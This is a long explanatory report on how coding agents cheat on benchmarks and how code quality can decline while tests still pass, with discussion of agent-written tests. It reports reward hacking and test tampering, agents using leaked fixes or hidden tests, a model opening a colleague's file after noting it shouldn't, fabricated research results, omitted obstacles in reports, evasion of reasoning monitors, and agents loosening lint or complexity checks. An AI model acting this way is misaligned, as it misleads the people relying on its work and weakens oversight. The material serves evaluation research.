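IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* asks whether businesses should consider the overall averages when they choose a model. Those averages could be badly misleading for choosing a coding agent. GPT-6 Sol has one of the higher averages but never looked for a fix in the software tasks, while DeepSeek V4 Pro looked for one in about two thirds of them. The software figures are rough, though, because with 20 tasks, a score of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

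A model with a low score on CheatBench's software tasks may still fit its code to the tests or tamper with them. When Phan and colleagues ran the older GPT-5, it scored 0% on those tasks, despite having passed 76% of ImpossibleBench's one-off tasks. ImpossibleBench measures fitting and tampering, while CheatBench's software tasks mostly measure whether a model looks up the answer.

Reminders reduced cheating in most of the models Phan and colleagues tried them on. Adding "Don't cheat!" to the prompt lowered GPT-6 Astra's average cheating rate across ten categories from 47% to 3%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's only from 75% to 59%. In the software category, Muse Spark's rate fell from 50% to 35%. Telling agents to do their own work slightly raised Gemini's average. Cheating also depended on the software that connects the model to its tools. When Phan and colleagues replaced Meta's own agent software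 with a general-purpose alternative, Muse Spark's average over the nine categories that use such software rose from 42% to 97%.

A tracker launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026 gives lower rates for some models. It tests agents in 25 scenarios across 11 environments and counts as cheating any tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free space in a shared build cache and deleted a file another team was using. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of scenarios and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* (Fakti.bg) adds rates of 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. These figures also include tasks other than coding.

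OpenAI has acknowledged the problem in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The GPT-5.6 card, as quoted by R&D World, mentions "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". According to the GPT-6.2 card, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models' results were similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment evaluations. But the new models were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work, and GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. So a falling rate of detected cheating could mean that models cheat less or that they hide it better.

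### When the answer is in the project's history

SWE-bench tasks come from bugs that developers have already fixed, so a copy of the project may contain the fix in its stored history. To measure how much this matters, Liu and colleagues ran an agent using Qwen3.8-27B on SWE-bench Pro twice, first with the history and network open (the default), then with the later history removed and the network blocked.

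| | History and network open | History removed, network blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 60 | 60 |
| Solved | 39 (65%) | 30 (50%) |
| Used a leaked answer | 19 | 0 |

Of the 19 attempts that used a leaked answer, 17 found the developers' fix in the history, 13 read the tests that would grade the work, and 7 obtained source code over the network. Many did more than one of these.

Nineteen attempts used leaked answers, but closing the leaks reduced the number of successes by only nine. The agent could probably have solved about half of the 19 bugs without help. It therefore used the leaks even when it wasn't stuck. The table comparing weaker and stronger models is based on the assumption that agents use leaks only when they are stuck.

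With 60 attempts in each setting, chance alone could move the 15-point difference by about 17 points either way. Blocking the network may also have prevented some legitimate solutions that needed to download a library. But the drop from 19 leaked answers to none is much too large to be due to chance. Liu and colleagues isolate their training runs in the same way.

Cheating also inflates scores on cybersecurity tasks. In the blog version of *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), 22 models passed an average of 41.5% of their tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Explicit warnings cut the share of attempts that involved cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but they made some models cheat more. Agents that still cheated shifted from searching the web to probing the evaluation software. Banning one method of cheating may therefore lead an agent to try another, whereas removing the answer blocks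 that method whether or not the agent follows instructions.

### How cheating changed METR's estimate

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried in June to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's "50% time horizon". This is the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it used exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

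METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The estimates differ so much because the time horizon depends heavily on a few long tasks. Suppose a model attempts ten of them, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails the other two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% if the five cheating attempts are left out. The model's 50% time horizon is therefore shorter than these tasks under the first rule and longer under the other two.

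None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved the task honestly, as Liu and colleagues' results suggest it sometimes could. Counting it as success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Leaving out cheating attempts removes the tasks on which the model cheated, which for METR included several of the most informative long ones. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lowest estimate puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The highest would put it far ahead of both.

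METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. It was also somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, which suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. METR says it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection.

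### Does it matter whether the agent meant to cheat?

An agent's intent hardly matters when deciding whether to merge its patch. A lookup table gives wrong answers on new inputs whether the agent meant to deceive anyone or thought the examples were the whole task. AISI therefore defines cheating by what the model does, as breaking a stated rule or going outside what the task allows to reach the goal by a shortcut. It doesn't think the models are trying to deceive anyone.

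Intent matters more for predicting what an agent will do next. Clearer instructions should correct an agent that misread the task, but they may not stop one that knows what the user wants and does something else. GPT-5's fall to 1% on the LiveCodeBench tasks suggests that, without other guidance, it had mostly been treating the tests as the goal. By contrast, Phan and colleagues describe Claude Opus 5 trying to design a protein for a work test. After seven of its designs were rejected, it found a colleague's file, wrote that it shouldn't look at or copy the work, and opened the file in its next command.

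A model's intent is often hard to judge from what it writes. Help Net Security reports that when models in AISI's tests were asked about their cheating, they admitted it and called it wrong less than half the time. Some wrote almost no reasoning before the step where they cheated. Phan and colleagues found that agents cheated in 75% of the attempts in which they voiced a suspicion that someone was testing their honesty, compared with 62% of the rest. Harder tasks could cause both the suspicion and the cheating, so this doesn't show that suspicion makes agents cheat.

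### Are everyday rates lower?

Agents probably exploit tests less often in ordinary work than on impossible tasks. An agent that has failed honestly nine times and can't stop is in an unusual position. The task can also seem to invite cheating. Phan and colleagues repeated an experiment in which agents played chess with an engine within reach. When the prompt mentioned beating the best chess algorithms, which no language model can do unaided, GPT-6 Astra used the engine in 90% of games and Claude Fable 5.1 in 30%. When it mentioned playing against "other players", the rates fell to 15% and 0%. Each figure comes from only 20 games, but changing one sentence clearly made a large difference.

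Phan and colleagues therefore tried to make success look possible in CheatBench, but in several categories honest work can't succeed. The checker for a jigsaw-counting task rejects the true number of pieces, and the reviewer in the business task never gives honest work the verdict the agent is asked to get. CheatBench's overall averages may be inflated for the same reason as ImpossibleBench's. The software category uses real bugs, so its figures are probably closer to everyday behaviour.

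Agents could still cheat often on ordinary tasks. Zhong and colleagues' monitors also flagged some passing attempts on the original, solvable benchmarks, and most of the flagged attempts the researchers read were cheating. Liu and colleagues' agent used leaked answers in almost a third of its attempts at ordinary benchmark tasks. An agent fixing a company's new bugs has no published fix to find, but it could still special-case the tests or edit them.

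The audits described earlier found many tests in real suites that reject correct code. An agent whose correct fix keeps failing such a test can either report the test or get around it, much like an agent in ImpossibleBench.

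## What can get worse while every test stays green?

Filters and training both depend only on test results, so a tidy patch and a messy one count the same if both pass. Structure, duplication, speed, security, patch size and ease of review therefore don't affect selection unless someone writes a check for them.

The median function from the first section could find the middle value by counting, for each number in the list, how many others are smaller. If it handled repeated numbers correctly, it would pass every test the sorting version passes. On a list of 100,000 numbers, it would make about ten billion comparisons, while sorting needs fewer than two million. The inefficient code that Carlini's compiler generated is a similar case, because compiler tests mainly check what a compiled program does, not how fast it runs.

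Security is harder to cover, because most tests do what a legitimate user would do. Suppose a function returns an invoice by its number without checking who is asking. The tests pass if each test customer asks only for their own invoice, but any customer can read everyone else's. GenProg's patches that removed security checks passed for the same reason.

A property that nobody selects for doesn't necessarily get worse, since language models have learned from plenty of well-organised code and may write tidy code by default. The risk is greatest when neglecting the property makes the tests easier to pass. For example, an agent that needs a slightly different version of a function can copy it and change two lines, which is quicker than making the original serve both purposes. The copy doesn't cause any current test to fail, but months later somebody may fix a bug in one version and not in the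 other.

### Later changes as a test of structure

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure code structure with tests. A hard-coded fix and a flexible one may both pass today, but the hard-coded one is more likely to cause problems when requirements change. Poor structure should therefore lead to test failures in later work.

The first version of SWE-CI has 100 tasks from 68 Python projects, and Chen and colleagues' results all come from that version. Each task pairs an old version of a project with one that is, on average, 233 days and 71 commits (saved sets of changes) newer. The agents start from the old version and try to pass the newer version's tests in up to 20 rounds:

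1. The benchmark runs the newer version's tests on the current code.
2. One agent, the "architect", reads the failures and the code and writes up to five requirements in plain language.
3. A second agent, the "programmer", edits the code to meet them. Neither agent may run the tests.

Suppose the old version passes 100 of the tests and the newer one passes 120. Code that passes 110 has closed half the gap and scores 0.5 for that round. Code that passes 90 has lost a tenth of what worked at the start and scores −0.1.

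The overall result, EvoScore, is a weighted average of these scores, with weight γ^i for round i. If γ is 1, all rounds count equally, and a larger γ gives more weight to later rounds. Suppose one agent scores 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 over three rounds, and another scores 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. With γ = 1, both get 0.6. With γ = 2, the weights are 2, 4 and 8, so the first agent gets 0.51 and the second 0.69.

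A more capable model passes more tests in late rounds even if its code is messy, so a high score there doesn't necessarily come from good structure. The score also depends on the total number of passing tests, so an agent that fixes ten tests and breaks five gets the same credit as one that fixes five and breaks none.

Chen and colleagues therefore counted regressions separately. Most of the 20 models avoided all regressions in fewer than a quarter of the tasks, and only two, both Claude Opus models, did so in more than half. This is a strict measure, because an agent fails it by breaking a single test in any round. An agent with a 7% chance of breaking something in each round would get through 20 rounds without a regression only 23% of the time.

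The programmer agent also had to submit its changes without testing them. In ordinary work, it could run the tests first, and CI would block many of the changes that broke something. Some regressions were also temporary. In *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents*, Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a later release of SWE-CI, with 226 tasks, and collected 453 patches whose regressions the agents later repaired in the same run. They looked only for repaired regressions, so their collection doesn't show what share of all regressions the agents repaired.

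The evidence that structure deteriorated over the rounds is weak. Regressions became more frequent in later rounds for only 12 of the 20 models. Chen and colleagues suggest another explanation, that agents meet the easy requirements first and then resort to trial and error on the hard ones.

### Agents that extend their own code

SWE-CI's agents start from code that people have already organised, whereas agents in *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) start from nothing and have to build on their own design. The benchmark has 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, a new session gets the previous session's code and an updated specification, which describes only the program's external behaviour. The agent never sees the tests or their results.

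In one problem, the agent has to build a tool that searches source code. At first the tool only needs to search Python files for exact text or simple patterns. Later checkpoints add two more languages, then searches based on the code's structure, then automatic fixes, and finally three more languages. An agent that scattered assumptions about Python through its first version has to undo them.

Orlanski and colleagues measure two kinds of decline. "Verbosity" is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. "Structural erosion" is the share of a program's complexity that sits in complex functions, meaning those with a cyclomatic complexity above 10. Cyclomatic complexity is roughly one plus the number of places where the code branches. To calculate how much each function adds to the program's complexity, they multiply its cyclomatic complexity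 by the square root of its number of lines.

Suppose a program has ten functions of 9 lines, each with three branches, and one function of 100 lines with 18 branches. Each small function contributes 4 × 3 = 12, or 120 in total, and the large one contributes 19 × 10 = 190. The program's erosion is 190/310, or 61%.

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models, and none solved a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of checkpoints, so most of this code was failing some hidden test while its quality declined. The two quality measures, erosion and verbosity, don't depend on whether the code works. Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. The agent had added a nearly identical pair of branches for each of seven command-line options instead of writing one function to handle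 them all.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 open-source Python projects written by people:

| | Agents' code | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

The agents wrote small new programs, while the human projects ranged from hobby code to frameworks with two million lines. The paper also reports that erosion grew five times as fast per step in the agents' code, but an agent's step is a whole new specification, whereas a step in a human project is the gap between two sampled commits. Projects with more than 10,000 stars on GitHub had slightly more erosion than the hobby projects (0.37 against 0.33), so high erosion doesn't stop a project from succeeding.

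Different figures for the same benchmark also circulate. For example, TechRadar's *What AI coding benchmarks still miss about software quality* gives a best solve rate of 17.2%, which comes from an earlier version of the benchmark with 20 problems and 93 checkpoints.

In another experiment, Orlanski and colleagues gave three models a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid. GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21, although its code generally still got worse from one checkpoint to the next. Its solve rate also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. GPT-5.4's solve rate fell from 10.7% to 9.2%, and GPT-5.3 Codex's stayed the same. This is some evidence that erosion is not a main cause of later failures, since the cleaner code should otherwise have passed more checkpoints.

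The extra instructions may have distracted the models from the specification, and three to eight checkpoints may be too few for tidy code to help. Even so, the experiment provides little evidence that reducing erosion makes later tasks easier for an agent.

*SWE-Milestone* also reports that models with scores above 80% on isolated tasks scored at most 38% when each task built on their own earlier work. But a missing or broken feature can make later tasks fail even when the code is well organised, so this drop combines the effects of poor structure and ordinary mistakes.

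### The same task on human code and agent code

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, largely removed the effect of broken features from their experiment. They took 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks, deleted the bodies of the relevant functions and had an agent rewrite them. They kept only rewrites that passed the project's existing tests and didn't already solve the benchmark task. The agent then attempted each remaining task twice, once starting from the human code and once from the rewrite.

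The table shows how many percentage points the success rate changed when the agent built on agent code instead of human code:

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

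Agents did worse on agent code in 12 of the 16 comparisons. Some of the differences are small because this table covers only tasks that were usable for all four models. Each gap on SWE-bench Multilingual is a single task out of 32, and the FeatBench results cover only 16 tasks. Each model attempted each version only once.

The combined results are more convincing. In 454 cases across all models and benchmarks, an agent succeeded on only one version of the code. It was the human version in 64% of those cases and the agent version in 36%. If it made no difference who wrote the code, the split should be close to even.

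Patel and colleagues found that cyclomatic complexity, length and similar measures of the rewritten code didn't help predict the direction of these splits. Changes to how the program checks its inputs or handles errors were a better predictor. When a rewrite included such changes, the odds that the agent would succeed only on the human code were 1.83 times as high. For example, where the human code stops with an error if a value is missing, an agent may substitute an empty value and carry on. The existing tests accept both versions, but a later change may depend on the error.

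So at least some of the trouble came from behaviour that no test had checked, rather than from tangled code. This explanation is only partial, because all the predictors together accounted for little of the variation, and a model that examined the failures traced only about a fifth of them to a change in untested behaviour. The rewrites also usually covered just a few functions, which left less room for structural problems than SlopCodeBench's longer sequences do.

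The experiment may also favour human code. Developers wrote the tests for the human version, so a correct fix built on the agent's version could fail them. The models may also have seen the human projects in training, which would make those projects easier for them to work on.

### How much agents change

In SWE-CI, all 20 models made smaller changes than the human developers. Chen and colleagues conclude that people use the extra lines to improve the code's structure, while agents do the minimum. But they told the programmer agent to make only necessary changes and forbade it to edit the test files, so the size of its patches is weak evidence of how agents behave without those instructions.

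With fewer restrictions, agents write more than developers. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, examined 7,660 successful attempts by 18 models using GitHub's Copilot CLI. On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers did. But most of the additional edits were tests and documentation, and the ratio for code alone was 0.86. On DeepSWE's longer tasks, most of the additional edits were code.

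Goel and colleagues undid each block of changed code separately and reran the tests to find out which blocks were needed. On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 11% of the blocks in an agent's patch were unnecessary by this measure, compared with 14% in a developer's.

A block that isn't needed to pass the tests may still do something useful. Goel and colleagues had a model write extra checks, which let them also count a block as needed if it changed the program's behaviour in the same way as the developers' fix. This reversed the result, putting the developers 4.5 percentage points ahead. The extra checks also showed that 89% of the agents' unneeded blocks changed what the program did, for instance by hiding an error on inputs similar to those in the task, so a reviewer can't assume these blocks are harmless.

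Models that solved more tasks didn't write tidier patches. On SWE-bench Verified, a model's success rate was almost unrelated to the share of its code that was needed. On DeepSWE, the more successful models tended to leave more unneeded code. We would expect this if the tests don't select for small changes, but the correlation can't establish the cause.

Selecting for smaller patches can also favor ones that are missing necessary code. Goel and colleagues removed every block that wasn't needed to pass the tests an agent could see. This removed 67% of the unneeded code, but more than half of the removed blocks were needed, and 11% of the trimmed patches no longer solved the task. GenProg's deletions are an extreme case of the same problem.

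How easy a change is to review depends on how it is arranged as well as on its size. Jiang and colleagues built a tool that splits a large patch into a series of smaller commits, each with one purpose, and checks that the project's tests still load after each commit. The tool split 131 large patches written by Claude Opus 4.6, which typically changed seven files each, into a median of eight commits per patch. The final code is the same either way, so testing the finished program cannot select for the version that is easier to review.

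Splitting a mixed change by purpose seems to help people understand it. Jiang and colleagues cite a controlled study by Tao and Kim in which participants answered questions about a mixed change more accurately when they saw it split this way. Agents sometimes benefit too. Jiang and colleagues gave agents the split history of a patch that had caused a regression and the result of an automatic search for the commit responsible. One model's repair success rate rose from 26.9% to 31.3% and another's from 30.8% to 36.0%. Of the other four models, two improved, one stayed the same and one did slightly worse.

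### Merging and reverting

Maintainers deciding whether to merge a patch can consider everything the tests leave out. Goel and colleagues report that, in a METR study, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests. A maintainer may refuse a patch because it is wrong, breaks something else or doesn't fit the project's style, so that figure is an upper limit on how often poor quality alone was the problem. Some of the refused patches would also need only a small correction, which an agent could make after a reviewer's comment.

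There is also evidence that output can rise without making outcomes worse. He et al. (July 2026) found that the number of pull requests (proposed changes) per developer doubled at one firm, while the share that developers merged and the share they later reverted stayed flat. If the additional changes had been much worse, developers should have rejected or reverted a larger share.

Code can get worse while the revert rate stays flat. Developers revert a change when it soon causes visible trouble and undoing it is easier than repairing it. Once other work depends on the change, they usually fix the fault in a new change, and the original still counts as a success. Sumner's team fixed the Bun port's regressions one by one without going back to the Zig version, so a revert rate would record no failure.

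Developers rarely revert a change because of duplicated code or oversized functions, which only slow down later work, and they can't revert one because of a security flaw they haven't discovered. The number of reverts can also grow while the revert rate stays flat. If 2% of changes are reverted and the number of changes doubles from 1,000 to 2,000, developers have 40 reverts to deal with instead of 20. If reviewers have twice as much to read and look less closely, the merge rate could stay flat even though quality falls.

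Better evidence would come from tracking the changed code for months. Researchers would count later fixes to the same lines and compare how long similar changes took before and after developers began using agents.

### Structural checks in CI

A team that cares about one of these properties can add a check for it to CI. A linter reads the code without running it and flags patterns such as unused variables or overlong lines. A complexity limit rejects functions with too many branches. An architecture check enforces rules about which parts of a program may use which others, such as a rule that web page code may not query the database directly. Security scanners look for patterns known to be dangerous.

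Static checks are fast and rarely flaky because they don't run the program. They also give the agent the exact location of the problem. Once a failed check blocks a merge, the property being checked counts towards selection, but only as the check measures it.

In SWE-CI, Chen and colleagues compared the agents' code with the developers' code on tasks the agents had solved. Code from 15 of the 20 models scored better than the developers' code on Pylint, a linter that mostly checks local conventions such as naming and line length. Code from all 20 scored worse on the maintainability index, which takes cyclomatic complexity into account. A team that required a good Pylint score would have accepted most of the code that did poorly on the index.

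A complexity limit is also easy to satisfy superficially. In the earlier example, the 100-line function with 18 branches gave the program an erosion of 61%. An agent could split that function into two, each with 50 lines and nine branches, and pass a dozen variables from the first to the second. Each new function would have a cyclomatic complexity of exactly 10. The program's erosion would drop to zero, but anyone trying to understand the code would still have to read both functions together.

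Other shortcuts need even less work. Many linters let a programmer switch off a rule with a comment, and the agent described in the section on test suites often raised the complexity limit instead of simplifying the function. An agent can get past an architecture rule by adding a module that only forwards database queries. Orlanski and colleagues kept their quality scores hidden from the agents, so their results don't show how well those scores would measure quality if agents had to meet a target.

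Teams can block the crudest shortcuts by preventing the agent from editing the settings, as they would with test files. When a team adds a complexity limit to an old project, it often has to exempt functions that already exceed the limit, and an agent can then keep adding branches to them. The team can stop this by comparing each function with its previous version and rejecting changes that make an exempt function more complex. Somebody still has to read the code, because the rule doesn't show whether the agent has divided it sensibly or only cut it in half.

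## Who should write the tests, and how can they be made stricter?

An agent that misreads a requirement can make the same mistake in its code and its test, so the test passes. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, give an example from Django, where a database filter called `isnull` was supposed to start rejecting any value other than true or false. An agent added a check and a test for this. But Python treats the number 1 as equal to True, so the check let 1 through and the benchmark's hidden test failed. The agent had apparently missed that case when writing both the code and its own test.

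In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) measured how far an agent's own passing tests can be trusted. They took 893 SWE-bench Verified runs in which the open model Qwen3.6-27B's own tests passed, and ran the benchmark's hidden tests on each patch as it stood when those tests first passed.

| What the agent had just run | Share of runs | Patches that failed the hidden tests |
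|---|---|---|
| The file that holds the hidden tests | 52% | 28% |
| Other tests in the project | 21% | 40% |
| Only a script of its own | 5% | 40% |
| Unclear | 22% | 30% |

In about half the runs, the agent ran the file where the hidden tests belong, but 28% of the patches from those runs were wrong. This can happen because the evaluators add the hidden tests after the run, so the agent's copy of the file doesn't contain them.

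Agents seldom fixed their own wrong patches by working longer. With mini-SWE-agent, a simple agent program, 25% to 34% of the runs that passed their own tests had a wrong patch, but only 2% to 6% later reached a correct one. With SWE-agent, which revised its patches more, 7% to 9% did. These figures come from one mid-sized model working on Python projects, and a stronger model may misread fewer bug reports.

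### What agents' tests check

Agents include tests in many of their changes. In *An Empirical Study of Tests in Agentic Pull Requests*, Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026) examined about 33,600 pull requests by agents in popular GitHub projects. The share that added or changed a test file rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. Much of the rise came from a change in which agents people used. All the January pull requests came from Devin, which continued to include tests in about a third of its pull requests. Most of the July ones came from Codex, which included tests in 58% of its pull requests. Haque and colleagues didn't assess the quality of the tests.

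An agent's test file may check very little. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and Sun, 2026) studied 5,000 recorded runs by six models and found that the agents' test files contained far more statements that print a value than assertions that check one. Printing helps an agent debug, but if the team keeps the file, a test that only prints values will pass even when they are wrong.

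Agents also make heavy use of mocks, which are stand-ins for real components during a test. Suppose a function saves a customer's name to a database that rejects names longer than 50 characters. A mock database that always returns "saved" makes the test fast and repeatable, but the test will pass even with an 80-character name. In the Django example from Gao, a mock recorded a call to flush, and the test passed although the wrong function had made the call.

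Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, analysed 1.2 million commits made in 2025 across 2,168 projects. Agents changed test files in 23% of their commits, compared with 13% for everyone else. When agents changed tests, they added mocks 36% of the time, compared with 26% for everyone else. The gap is modest, and some of the other commits probably contain unlabelled AI-written code. The researchers also didn't judge whether each mock was needed. They recommend putting guidance on mocking in the instruction files that agents read. A team can also keep some tests that use the real database, even if it runs them less often.

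### Agents can build programs they can't test well

*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to write complete test suites from written specifications, without seeing any code. It covers 165 applications and has an average of 74 faulty versions of each, with each version breaking a single requirement. The researchers also asked the same models to build the applications.

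| Model | Faulty versions caught | Tests that accept the correct program | Cost per suite | Reference tests passed by the model's own program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | $10.56 | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | $2.18 | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | $1.63 | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | $0.89 | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | $0.14 | 66.8% |
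| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | $0.03 | 65.4% |

The models mostly understood the specifications, since the better ones built programs that passed around 90% of the reference tests. They were worse at choosing what to test. In one case, the specification required a command to accept several file paths, and the faulty version ignored the second. Claude Opus 5 tested the command with two paths and caught the fault, while GPT-5.6 Sol tested it with only one. Giving agents the correct program to experiment with didn't raise their scores, which also suggests their trouble was in picking test cases rather than predicting the results.

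The faults are deliberately narrow. A typical reference suite has 679 tests, and 73% of the faults are each caught by exactly one of them, so the agents' suites might catch a larger share of ordinary bugs. GPT-5.6 Sol also caught more of the faulty versions when run at higher effort, going from 31.3% at its lowest setting ($0.45 per suite) to 46.5% at a much higher one (about $2.40).

Even a low percentage in the third column matters, because if 4% of the tests in a suite of 600 are wrong, a correct program fails 24 tests. Egashira and colleagues could find the wrong tests by running them on the correct program, and they removed them before counting the faults caught. A team building something new has no correct program to check its tests against, so an agent told to make every test pass may break good code to satisfy the wrong ones.

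### Writing the tests first

In test-driven development, the programmer writes the test before the code. *TDD Governance for Multi-Agent Code Generation via Prompt Engineering* (2026) describes Kent Beck's version, in which each cycle starts with a test for a small piece of behaviour. The programmer then writes a minimal solution that passes the test, and tidies the code afterwards. Seeing the test fail first shows that it can detect the missing behaviour.

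For the median function, the shortest code that passes a first test on [3, 1, 2] is "return 2". A programmer who works this way knows that the code is temporary and writes another test that requires a more general solution. An agent that runs out of tests too early can end up with something like version C, the lookup table. Writing the test first doesn't correct a misread requirement either, because the same agent interprets the requirement for both the test and the code.

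The evidence on test-driven agents is mixed. In *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026), agents using MiniMax M3 built 20 web applications, and every test-driven workflow scored higher on average than the same agent without one. In these workflows, the model that wrote the application usually also tested it and reported the results. When a weaker model, Qwen3.5, did both the writing and the testing, the researchers suspected that unreliable test feedback was the bottleneck.

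*TDAD* (2026) reports the opposite result for a model with 30 billion parameters. Telling the model to use test-driven development raised its regression rate from 6.08% to 9.94%. The long instructions took up space the model needed for the project's code, and the agent attempted more ambitious fixes that touched more files. A short prompt with a map showing which existing tests each change could break counteracted both problems. Knowing which tests to run seems to have been more useful to a small model than a procedure.

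### Naming a technique isn't enough

In September 2026, a programmer published an experiment that compared many instructions of this kind. Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, had to implement Zstandard, a widely used compression format, in Rust. Most of the 26 prompt conditions named a testing technique or tool, and one gave no extra instruction. The programmer also tried four skills, which are longer instruction files that an agent can open. Each condition had 80 runs at each of two effort levels, and its score was the share of runs that passed every hidden test.

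No condition did much better than the rest, and giving no instruction did better than most of them. "Make no mistakes", which the programmer included as a joke, did about as well as no instruction. Test-driven development did worse than average, both here and in a smaller trial on an email protocol, even though it greatly changed how the agents worked. Agents told to use it wrote twice as many tests, and in 67 of 160 runs they had a failing test before they had written much of the program, which never happened without the instruction. But many of the tests were too easy. For example, Zstandard can split data into four streams, and the agents often tested this with four identical streams, so the test would pass even if the program mixed them up.

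The other techniques mostly failed because the agents hardly used them. The agents wrote their usual tests, then added a token example of the technique named in the prompt.

A short skill that the programmer wrote in a couple of minutes scored highest. It told agents to look for places where subtle bugs were likely, list plausible misreadings, and find an input on which the right and wrong readings give different results. In the median example, [1, 2, 3, 4] is such an input, because version B returns 3 instead of 2.5. Both versions return 2 on [1, 2, 2, 4].

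Even this skill didn't work as intended. It asked agents to rederive the risky parts in a fresh session, but they almost never did. One agent correctly noted that Zstandard reads certain data in the reverse of the order it was written, and tested for this. But its test data was the same forwards and backwards, so a program that got the order wrong still passed.

The programmer has had better results in their own work by first guiding the agent in setting up a sensible test structure, then letting it add tests, reviewing what it did and correcting it in a few sentences. Another programmer's agents claimed to be writing snapshot tests, which compare a program's output with a stored copy, but were writing ordinary ones. On a different project, he got reasonable tests after moving the tests into a separate package and telling the agent to keep them there. These are personal experiences, and nobody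 has measured the benefit.

The experiment covers one main task, one model and one agent program. The programmer published few details of the set-up and warns against reading much into the ranking. The experiment shows that naming a technique in the prompt did little for this agent, but not how well the techniques work when someone applies them properly.

### A separate author

Tests written by a separate author may catch mistakes that the patch's author missed. Guo and colleagues had a separate test generator write tests from the issue, and kept only those that failed on the unpatched program. In the `isnull` example, a test that tries the number 1 would fail both before and after the patch, which exposes the mistake. The rule removes tests that pass without the patch, but it can't remove a test of behaviour that nobody asked for, because that test also fails on the unpatched program.

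The generated tests were one part of a review that also used automatic checks for errors introduced by the patch, and a language model to judge whatever remained undecided. The review rejected 76% of GPT-5.4's wrong patches and 80% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but it also rejected about two thirds of the correct ones, which is far too many for a team to use it as a gate. Most of these false rejections came from the model's judgements, so they don't show how reliable the tests were.

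A second session of the same model provides weaker independence. In the compression experiment, one prompt asked agents to audit their finished code, and 42 of the 160 runs used a separate agent for this. Those runs did worse than the others, though agents may have asked for help mainly when the work was already going badly.

People can provide an independent check on an agent's code without writing all the test code. For example, a person can specify that the median of [1, 2, 3, 4] should be 2.5, and an agent can write the test around that result. People's time is probably best spent on cases where two reasonable readings of the requirement would give different results.

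### Keeping tests held out

Held-out tests can expose code fitted to the visible ones, such as the fake C compiler in SpecBench. But hiding tests also gives the agent less feedback, which lowered scores on ImpossibleBench's solvable tasks. A common compromise is to show the agent some tests and run others only on the finished work.

To keep held-out tests from rejecting correct code, test writers should use only the names and behaviour given in the task and check that a second correct solution passes.

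Held-out tests gradually lose their value if their results guide revisions. Suppose a wrong patch has a 10% chance of passing them, and the team asks for a new attempt after each failure. If the agent makes up to ten independent attempts, all wrong, the chance that one passes is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. The agent never sees the tests, but the team uses their results to choose a patch. If the team then runs the chosen patch on a fresh set of tests that wrong patches also pass 10% of the time, the chance that a wrong patch passes both sets falls to 6.5%.

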